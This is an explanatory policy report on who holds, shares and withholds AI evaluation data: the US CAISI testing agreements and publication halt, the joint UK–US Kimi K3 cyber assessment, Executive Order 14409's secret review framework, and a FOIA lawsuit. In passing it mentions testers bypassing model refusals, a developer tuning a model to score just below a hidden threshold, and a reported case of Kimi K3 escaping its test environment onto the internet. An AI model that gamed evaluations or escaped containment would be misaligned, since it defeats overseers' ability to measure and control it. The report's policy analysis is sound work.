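# Disclosing and withholding AI evaluation data: developers, government testers and allied governments

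## What evaluation data is, who holds it, and the usual grounds for withholding it

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. Developers test their own models before release. Since 2023, governments have also set up public bodies to run tests, mostly to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. These government testers depend on companies for access to the model, often before any customer has it (pre-release access), and they usually learn the results of a company's own tests only if the company shares them. Developers also depend on governments, because officials with secret knowledge of weapons can judge answers that company staff cannot. A developer can fix the problems these officials find only if they share their findings.

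"Evaluation data" means everything that a test of an AI system uses or produces. Different parties hold different parts of it, and releasing some parts could do much more harm than releasing others.

### What is in a test file

In an invented case, a company called Marlow has built a model called Tern and plans to start selling it in six weeks. A government tester wants to know how good Tern is at breaking into computer networks.

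The tester first needs access to the model, and the results depend heavily on which version Marlow hands over. The customer version refuses most requests that look like hacking, so it completes 9 of the tester's 100 tasks. Marlow also has a version without those refusals, which completes 46. The 9 is a fair estimate of what an ordinary customer could get out of Tern on the day of release. The 46 is closer to what a determined attacker could get after finding a way round the refusals, and a tester with only the customer version would never see it. Real developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a US government release of May 2026.

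The file also includes results from Marlow, which ran Tern on its own hacking tasks and reports a success rate of 20 per cent.

A reader needs the raw records to interpret that 20 per cent. These are the transcripts, which log each step the model took, and the settings, such as the number of attempts, the time limit and the available tools. Suppose Marlow gave Tern one attempt at each task. If an attacker can try ten times, and every attempt has the same independent one-in-five chance, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. The true figure would therefore probably be lower, but nobody can work out how much lower from the headline score. A reader could also use the transcripts to check whether Tern solved a task itself or found the answer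 in a file that someone had left on the test machine.

The tester's questions are the 100 tasks, with their answers and scoring rules. Marlow would like to see them, if only to check that the tasks Tern failed were solvable. The tester has a good reason to refuse, because Marlow could train the next version of Tern on them, on purpose or by accident.

Finally, evaluation data includes the tester's results and comparisons. The tester has a score for Tern, a written report and a ranking of Tern against four rival models that it ran on the same tasks. Marlow could not produce that ranking itself before release, because its rivals do not give it access to their unreleased models.

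### Four public bodies, one with power to compel

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it took the longer name that heads its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and cannot compel them to disclose anything.

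Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. It is the only one of the four bodies whose requests have legal force, because the Commission can demand documents under the Act and fine a developer that refuses.

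The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is part of the White House. Its director advises the President on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across departments, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director*. DeBacker (2021) explained in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* that the director has no legal authority of his own to compel companies, though the President could delegate some to him, including the power to require information from them under the Defense Production Act, a law on mobilising industry for national defence.

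### Four directions of travel

Most disputes concern data going from developer to government, as when Marlow gives the tester access to its model, Tern, or sends its own scores and transcripts. Where no law requires this, the developer decides what to share, and the tester may be unable to tell what was left out.

Data also goes from government to developer. If the tester finds wording that gets past Tern's refusals, Marlow can fix the weakness before release only if it knows about it. NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of CAISI's agreements with developers, and a developer would struggle to improve a product from a pass or fail result alone.

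Government bodies share with each other within a country and between allies. NIST reports that evaluators from several US agencies take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* set out an agreement between the two countries' institutes to test models jointly and to share research findings and access to models. Such an exchange also involves the company that owns the model. If Marlow lends Tern to the US government on condition that nobody else sees it, the agreement between the two countries does not settle whether the UK government may have it.

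Any of these holders can also publish. Developers usually issue a report with a new model, testers may issue their own, and a citizen can sometimes obtain official papers through a freedom-of-information request. But the public has difficulty noticing when results are missing, because outside researchers won't think to ask for results on a model they have never heard of. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

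### Two early rules on what to hand over

The first US attempt to make the flow from developer to government compulsory was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Under section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their red-team tests, in which people attack a model on purpose to find out what harm it can be made to do. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act. NIST was to write guidance on such tests, and until it did so companies had to report any red-teaming they had carried out on four subjects:

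- lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors
- finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself

They also had to describe what they had done to reduce the risks.

Until Commerce set other criteria, the duty applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A senior official quoted by CIO Dive understood that the general threshold would cover no system then on the market. Before NIST issued its guidance, a company that had never tested for self-replication, for example, had no result to report. Section 4.2 also did not expressly require companies to give the government access to the model, so officials could have received Marlow's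 20 per cent figure without being able to run Tern themselves. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The executive order on AI that he signed in June 2026 keeps oversight voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The other early text is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to them in May 2024, around a summit in Seoul. In Paragraph VII, as archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to be open with the public about how they assess and manage risk, except where the added danger or the loss of commercial secrets would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The more detailed information that they keep from the public should go instead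 to "trusted actors", among them their home governments or a body those governments appoint, "as appropriate".

The commitments say companies "will" be transparent with the public but only "should" share the rest with governments "as appropriate", which leaves the choice with the companies. The text defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so OpenAI's is the US government and Zhipu.ai's is the Chinese government. Britain, which announced the commitments jointly with South Korea, could receive non-public information about an American model only as one of the unnamed "trusted actors".

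The signatories also did not appoint anyone to judge what is disproportionate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, tried to apply the wording item by item to what companies know before they train a model. He rejected the complaint that disclosure is a burden, arguing that companies already hold all of this information. But for training dates, computing power, datasets and expected capability, he concluded only that commercial sensitivity and public benefit "must be weighed against one another", and the wording gives little more guidance than that.

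### Six grounds for withholding

Commercial sensitivity and added risk, the two exceptions in the Seoul text, are the grounds developers most naturally invoke. Governments and test-makers have others.

Trade secrets protect a company's investment from its competitors. A full account of how Marlow built Tern would give rivals clues to its costs and release date. But withholding these facts makes it harder for an assessor to catch errors. Belfield noted that training time, computing power, dataset size and predicted capability should be consistent with one another, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions, and the check is weaker if any of the four is missing. Companies may also have other motives for claiming trade secrecy. They have called their training data commercially sensitive, while critics have alleged, as Belfield reported, that openness would expose copyrighted material and supply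 evidence for lawsuits. The trade-secret argument is strongest against publication and much weaker against sharing data with a tester who is bound to secrecy. The US order of June 2026 provides for "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" when federal agencies get access to models, as The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* reported.

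The second Seoul exception covers details that would be dangerous to publish. A transcript of Tern breaking into a hospital's network also shows readers how to do it. Withholding the transcript protects the hospital but prevents readers from checking whether the break-in was as serious as the tester claims. Belfield suggested that a company could say publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell the government privately where it stands on a five-level scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. The same approach would work for Tern, with the public seeing a score and a description of the task, and the tester seeing the full transcript.

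National security classification is a legal status that only a government can give information, and it restricts access to people with clearance. It protects intelligence sources and military knowledge, including the knowledge of weapons that officials use to grade a model's answers. It can exclude the developer as well as the public. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the June 2026 order requires three agencies to maintain a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers. If Marlow learned that Tern had crossed a threshold but could not see the threshold or the tasks, it would have little basis for disputing the finding or fixing the model.

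Testers have their own reason to withhold data, which is to protect the test. Once the questions are in a model's training data, a high score may reflect only memorization. A held-out test, whose questions stay hidden from developers, avoids this, but nobody outside can find a faulty question or repeat the measurement. The questions are also hard to keep secret. If the tester runs its 100 tasks on Marlow's servers, Marlow receives the questions, and the tester has to trust the company not to keep them.

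An assessor usually loses least by going without personal and legally privileged material. An assessor rarely needs the names of the people who tested Tern, or the advice Marlow's lawyers gave about the results. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request US federal agencies' records, exempts nine categories from disclosure, as the D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, noted. Exemption Six concerns personal privacy, and Exemption Five includes communications between lawyer and client. In 2021 the White House science office, OSTP (2021), used both when it released only part of its records on a national commission on AI. The risk for an assessor is that a company will claim privilege too broadly. Privilege protects the lawyers' advice, but it doesn't cover a test score just because Marlow sent the score to a lawyer.

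Exemption Five also covers the government's "deliberative process", the opinions and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision. This is one form of the last ground for withholding, that an official process is unfinished. It lets officials advise frankly and keeps a provisional figure from being taken as final. The tester's 46, for example, might become 41 once somebody notices that five of the tasks were marked wrongly. But withholding also delays the assessor, and pre-release testing has little time to spare. Tern goes on sale in six weeks, so a result that arrives in the seventh week comes too late to change the release. Governments have used the same ground against each other. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that British access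 resumed after 17 days. On Tern's timetable, that delay would take up 17 of the 42 days available for testing.

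## US testing agreements and the halt to published results

CAISI cannot require developers to provide their models, so it gets early access by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST said the earlier partnerships had also changed to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 policy programme. Within five weeks White House officials had told CAISI to delete the announcement and stop publishing its assessments of models.

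### What developers hand over, and on what terms

Under the agreements, CAISI tests models before release, retests some afterwards and does research with the companies. Officials said they were looking for threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards, like the second version of Tern.

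The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can ask Tern secret questions that they could not enter on Marlow's ordinary servers. Marlow's engineers might be unable to check the classified results.

In its summary of the agreements, NIST did not say how long CAISI may keep what it receives, or whether CAISI holds copies of models without safeguards or only queries them on the developers' servers. Keeping a copy of such a model is riskier than keeping the customer version, because anyone who stole it would not have to get around refusals.

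The rules on passing data onward are just as unclear. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, so some of the data evidently goes beyond the Commerce Department. The published summary does not settle whether those agencies could keep Tern's transcripts, use them in an investigation of Marlow or give them to an allied government.

Another issue is who controls publication. If a developer can veto a report, the reports that appear will tend to be flattering. If CAISI alone decides, a developer risks a damaging headline in the week of a product launch and may share less with CAISI next time. NIST's list of CAISI publications, as of 4 June 2026, includes two joint pre-deployment tests with CAISI's British counterpart from before the institute was renamed. Whether the renegotiated agreements would still permit such a report is not public. The events of June showed that the White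 House can also stop a report, whatever CAISI and the developer have agreed.

### What developers report getting back

With each major model, developers publish a document, usually called a system card or model card, that describes the model's tests and known weaknesses. These cards are one of the few places outsiders can look for the results of government testing. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared two of them, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models. Both listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI but none found by CAISI.

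It is plausible that CAISI found nothing, because it has much less money and far fewer people to look for faults than AISI, its British counterpart. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer counted about $15 million for this year, including half of a two-year loan, and put AISI's funding at almost six times that and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

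But the cards would look the same if CAISI had found serious weaknesses in a classified test and the developer could not mention them, or if CAISI had reported them privately and the developer chose to omit them. CAISI's staff include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer described its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. So the absence of CAISI's findings from two system cards is weak evidence about the quality of its testing. A card that listed the versions CAISI received, the time it had and the number of problems it reported would let readers tell these possibilities apart without describing any weaknesses.

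### The deleted announcement

The May announcement stayed online for less than a week. By the afternoon of Monday 11 May, its link on the Commerce Department's website returned an error message, and it later led to CAISI's general website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

Hindustan Times published an explanation in June in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story by Amrith Ramkumar. People familiar with the matter told him that White House officials had instructed CAISI to remove the page while the administration completed the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. On this account, the page was withheld because an official process was unfinished. That reason fits oddly, since the agreements were already signed and the page described what the government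 had done, not a draft of what it might do.

Deleting the page kept almost nothing secret, since news organisations had already reported the deals and copies of the page survive. CAISI also continued testing. But the deletion removed an official summary of the new terms that, though short on detail, people could have cited to hold CAISI or the companies to them. On 4 June, the newest item on NIST's list of CAISI publications was an evaluation of a Chinese model.

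### Published results on Chinese models

That item was typical of what CAISI had chosen to publish about particular models since it was renamed. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was to collaborate with leading American developers, as the same NIST list shows. But it was to research and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of how far Chinese models followed Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted that passage of the plan in a letter to Lutnick.

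CAISI's first report under this policy, published on 30 September 2025, covered several leading models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and had the phrase "shortcomings and risks" in its title. Senator Budd's office later praised CAISI for exposing significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The evaluation data thus served as consumer advice and, to some extent, as trade policy.

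In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, on cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the model as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American ones. An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026.

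All of these were open-weight models or came from companies that release them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the model. CAISI needs no agreement to test one and owes the developer no confidentiality. Other researchers can also repeat the test and catch mistakes.

The most complete figures are for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, which CAISI and AISI tested together. They published their results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. In one of the tests, ExploitBench, a model has to develop a working attack on a given software vulnerability from beginning to end.

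Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, which the evaluators did not name. The gap was starker for full exploits, which let the attacker run any code on the target. The leading US models achieved these in 20 of 41 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, achieved none. Kimi K3's 32.2 per cent must therefore have come from partial exploits or other tasks.

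Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of that size, even with only 41 tasks. If each task is treated as an independent trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is roughly 33 to 65 per cent for 20 successes in 41, and zero to about 9 per cent for no successes. However, the 20 may count every task that at least one of several American models solved, in which case it would overstate what any single one of them can do.

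The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had directed it to and given it access to the network. Part of the testing used a simulated network with no active defenders, as The Decoder pointed out, so a real target would be harder to attack. CAISI also tracked American and Chinese models from early 2025 on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. It found that both groups were improving but the Chinese models were still behind.

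### Named rivals and unnamed partners

The comparison seems to have been reasonably fair on the central question of hacking ability. The Decoder reported that the evaluators ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so refusals did not lower the American scores. Comparing Kimi K3 with the customer versions would have mixed up the models' abilities with the restrictions their developers place on them.

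Testing the American models with their safeguards switched off also makes the findings on safeguards one-sided. The evaluators wrote, in a passage Khanna quoted, that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. These tests can't show whether the American models' safeguards would have prevented such attempts. A reader may wrongly conclude that the evaluators compared the safeguards of both countries' models and found only the Chinese ones inadequate.

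The test conditions may also have lowered Kimi K3's score. Evaluators usually cap the amount of text a model can generate in one attempt, and a model that reasons at length may reach the cap before it finishes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has acknowledged that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. A slight underestimate would not close a gap of 44 percentage points, but it could affect estimates of how many months behind the Chinese models are. AISI planned to retest Kimi K3 on the same basis as two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, once Moonshot released the weights.

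The average of 76.2 per cent is harder to defend. If it covered three models, their scores could have been 77, 76 and 75.6, or 90, 88 and 50.6. In the first case every leading American developer is far ahead of Moonshot, while in the second one of them is closer to Moonshot than to its American rivals. Policymakers tracking how fast Chinese companies are catching up would draw different conclusions from the two sets of scores, as would customers choosing between the American models.

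ExploitBench measures the ability to attack, although press coverage treated the result as a contest that China was losing. Anyone worried about attacks on hospitals and power companies should be more alarmed by the unnamed models, which averaged 76.2 per cent, than by the one that scored 32.2 per cent.

There are decent reasons for treating American and Chinese developers differently. Some American results concern models that are not yet on sale, and publishing them early would reveal a company's plans. American developers take part voluntarily, so a tester who embarrasses them may lose access, and with it the chance to get weaknesses fixed before release. Moonshot and DeepSeek had given CAISI no access that it could lose. I don't think these reasons justify withholding results for models already on sale, and AISI's practice suggests that governments don't need to withhold them.

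AISI has published scores for named American models. On AISI's hardest set of hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4 per cent and Mythos 68.6 per cent, Digital Today reported. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-stage simulated break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts. No model completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. Because AISI gave the number of attempts, readers can estimate the uncertainty in the network result. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 per cent.

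Removing the names, as the two institutes did for the American models in the Kimi K3 report, is a compromise between publishing named scores and publishing nothing. Suppose AISI published Tern's score as that of "Model C". Readers would learn how far apart the best and worst models are and whether models in general are becoming more dangerous, and Marlow's competitors could not use the score in advertisements. But a hospital choosing a supplier could not tell which score was Tern's. Some readers might still identify the developer, because only a handful of companies build models at this level, and a test date combined with an unusual score could reveal which one it was. Anonymity is at least even-handed when it covers every developer, but the Kimi K3 report withheld the names of the American models while naming Moonshot's in its title.

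### The June instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the new executive order. The account, which the Hindustan Times reprinted, rests mostly on unnamed sources. In a statement, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the administration was working closely together, but she did not explain the instruction.

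The sources linked the instruction to growing concern about national security, after models such as Anthropic's Mythos proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks. That concern is a good reason to withhold a working exploit, or a transcript that teaches readers to build one, but a much weaker reason to withhold every assessment. Mathematics scores, for example, don't help anyone break into a network, and CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking covered mathematics and scientific knowledge as well as hacking.

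The other reason, that officials were still implementing the order, can justify a pause but not a permanent halt, because it should matter less as the work gets done. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release the text, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing. They complained that the order directed a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. A national-security memorandum from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI could share its work only because it is a civilian agency, so the public is unlikely to see the findings if security agencies take over the testing. David Sacks, a White House adviser on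 AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

OpenAI sided with CAISI and talked to administration officials about the importance of preserving its power. In a policy paper published the week before the Journal's story, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies.

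OpenAI had its own interests in supporting CAISI. It had worked with CAISI since 2024, and analysts expected that companies might have to change their release plans if security officials could delay models they judged too risky. OpenAI supported CAISI's budget and authority, but the Journal did not report that it had asked CAISI to publish OpenAI's scores. Still, the company's support counts against one possible defence of the halt, that CAISI's publications were driving developers away.

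Objections came from both parties in Congress. On 26 June the office of Senator Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd called the National Security Agency's cybersecurity expertise world-class and wanted the agency and CAISI to work together. He argued that open findings help other researchers and the independent groups that design tests. His argument also holds for methods, because a laboratory that can read how CAISI measured something can criticise or improve the measurement. Classified testing prevents most of that criticism.

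Khanna followed on 13 August with a letter demanding the specific justification for the halt and for the deleted announcement. Both men drew their examples from Chinese models, and neither complained about how little the public had seen about American models. American models accounted for at least some of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by May.

The Commerce Department blocked Mythos and Fable by imposing export controls on the two models. CAISI seems to have tested at least one of them only days before Anthropic took it offline, according to Transformer, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities. Yet Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence and that the decision came out of a struggle between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Because no assessment was published, neither Anthropic's customers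 nor its critics could compare the decision with the government's evidence.

### What has appeared since June

The Kimi K3 report still came out on 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's story, so the halt was not complete. Officials may have meant the instruction to cover mainly American models, or they may have made an exception for a Chinese model that was about to become free to download. Another possible reason is that the British institute, as a joint author, could presumably have published its own findings anyway. The administration has not released the instruction, so its scope is not publicly known.

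The report was also narrower than envisaged in the Action Plan. It dealt with cyber capabilities, and Khanna, citing press reports, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Neither reason for the halt easily explains this. The administration had itself told CAISI to study the subject and publish where appropriate, and publishing evidence that a chatbot repeats government slogans would not help hackers.

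Outside researchers partly filled the gap left by the halt to published results. In August one of them reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. Khanna used the incident to press the department on how it would handle future Chinese models. Researchers don't have to wait for a government report when they can run a model themselves, but they can't do this with an unreleased American model.

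By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, so the July report may have been an exception rather than the start of a recovery. The institute had also lost two directors. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment in April, and his successor, Fall, resigned in July. NIST itself had an acting director.

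Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Regular publication would let outsiders test that fear by comparing CAISI's scores with AISI's for the same models and asking about any large difference.

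## The US framework for reviewing models, and the lawsuit to see it

When officials halted CAISI's reports, they were implementing Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most capable AI models before release. Officials finished the framework for that review two months later and decided not to publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued four agencies to get the text. On 30 October the government replied that it would not release any part of the framework.

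### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to design the review: the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary, among others. The order does not mention CAISI, which can contribute only through its parent body, NIST.

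The departments had to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Skill at hacking is the only criterion in the order, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

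Developers and researchers may see the assessments "as appropriate", so they have no right to a score. Suppose the secret threshold is 40 tasks out of 100, and Marlow's model Tern completes 46. If the tasks are a random sample of hacking jobs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Tern's true success rate is about 36 to 56 per cent. The true rate could therefore be below the threshold, and Marlow would have no way to show it.

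There are good reasons to keep such a benchmark secret. Foreign intelligence services could learn from the tasks which attacks the NSA worries about most, and a company that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

Classifying the benchmark also prevents the public from obtaining it through a freedom-of-information request, because properly classified records are exempt. An agency that sets a binding threshold for companies normally has to publish it, and companies can challenge it in court. This threshold isn't formally binding, because taking part in the review is voluntary, so the NSA can apply it without publishing it or following the other procedures that usually accompany regulation.

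A developer can ask the government to assess a model during development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these organisations together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If Marlow gave the government access for the first 30 of the 42 days before Tern's launch, its trusted partners would have 12 days to use Tern to find weaknesses in their own systems.

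The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May allowed 90 days. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases. Ninety days would have delayed Tern's launch by at least 48 days. But a tester who gets 30 days instead of 90 has less time to repeat surprising results or try new ways round a model's refusals. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change a minor win for the industry in an order that was otherwise much the same.

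To protect developers' data, the order also calls for "use" and "nondisclosure" requirements on the government's access, in addition to the confidentiality and security safeguards. A strict limit on use could keep Tern's transcripts out of an investigation of Marlow. However, section 3 lets the agencies decide which protections are "appropriate", and under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If an official leaked Tern's transcripts, Marlow would have to rely on a separate contract or on other laws, such as the one that makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets.

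Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. But the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and the government used one of them to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave the company 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the models' worldwide suspension, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary review would know that the government had a much harsher option.

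### The finished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but would not describe its contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. White House staff went through the framework with invited companies the next day. Three sources told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish it and would give details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

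Some of the framework's contents leaked anyway, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collected what people briefed on the meetings had told Axios. By their account, a covered model is a closed-source system, meaning one its developer does not release for download, with advanced capabilities that could pose a national security risk. The framework apparently does not define those terms clearly. It excludes open-source models, so a downloadable model as good at hacking as Tern would escape review.

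The reported definition also seems broader than the order's, which mentions only cyber capabilities. "A risk to national security" could include help with biological weapons. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether officials widened the review or the sources paraphrased loosely.

The same sources described a 30-day review in which officials from several parts of the administration examine the model in a high-security environment that logs every access. The company's own employees would have restricted access during the review. This would reduce the risk of theft, but it could also keep Marlow's engineers from reproducing a weakness the officials had found or starting work on a fix. The effect depends on how strict the restriction is, which is unclear from the leaked accounts.

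### From the request to the refusal

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the National Cyber Director's office (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the export-control bureau. The group asked for the framework's full text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse through which AI companies and others share newly found software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or its thresholds.

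ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not answer the request for fast-track handling within the ten days allowed, and the science office asked Protect Democracy to resubmit its request by another route. The group sued on 1 September. Its proposed order would require the searches to be finished by 15 September and the records to be released by the end of the month, with a list justifying anything withheld (Protect Democracy, 2026).

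The group argued that the records would soon lose their value, because every new model that went through the review would be subject to rules that nobody could examine in time. Congress also had to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September. GOLD EAGLE depends on that law, which protects companies that share data on cyber threats.

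The science office produced 132 pages in mid-September, almost entirely redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, found little in them beyond confirmation that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record:

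- the framework's text
- the terms of GOLD EAGLE that officials had given to AI companies
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for both programmes

The identities of the participating AI companies were no longer a separate item. The September agreement on what to search for, and by when, was not necessarily a promise to release what turned up, though The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described the October refusal as coming "despite" it. Shortly before the agreement, the group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that she expected to agree on a production schedule.

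ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. Protect Democracy posted the letter and its index, and Bot Mutiny summarised them in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
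| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists nothing described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. Either officials gave companies no written terms or the search missed them.

If the dispute goes to judgment, the judge will decide afresh whether the exemptions apply, and the government must justify each one, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another case. Since 2016, agencies have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from disclosure, unless another law forbids disclosure. They must also release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government claims that none of the 60 pages contains such a part.

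Each exemption works independently, so the government needs only one valid exemption for each passage it withholds.

### The framework and the remark about unclassified material

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under the President's rules on secrecy. Under those rules, set out in a 2009 executive order, an official with the power to classify must identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Judges have little expertise in espionage or cyberwarfare, so they usually give these predictions considerable weight. In its letter, ONCD claims that disclosure could "cause grave damage to national security". This is close to the order's wording for Top Secret, the highest level of classification, which is "exceptionally grave damage".

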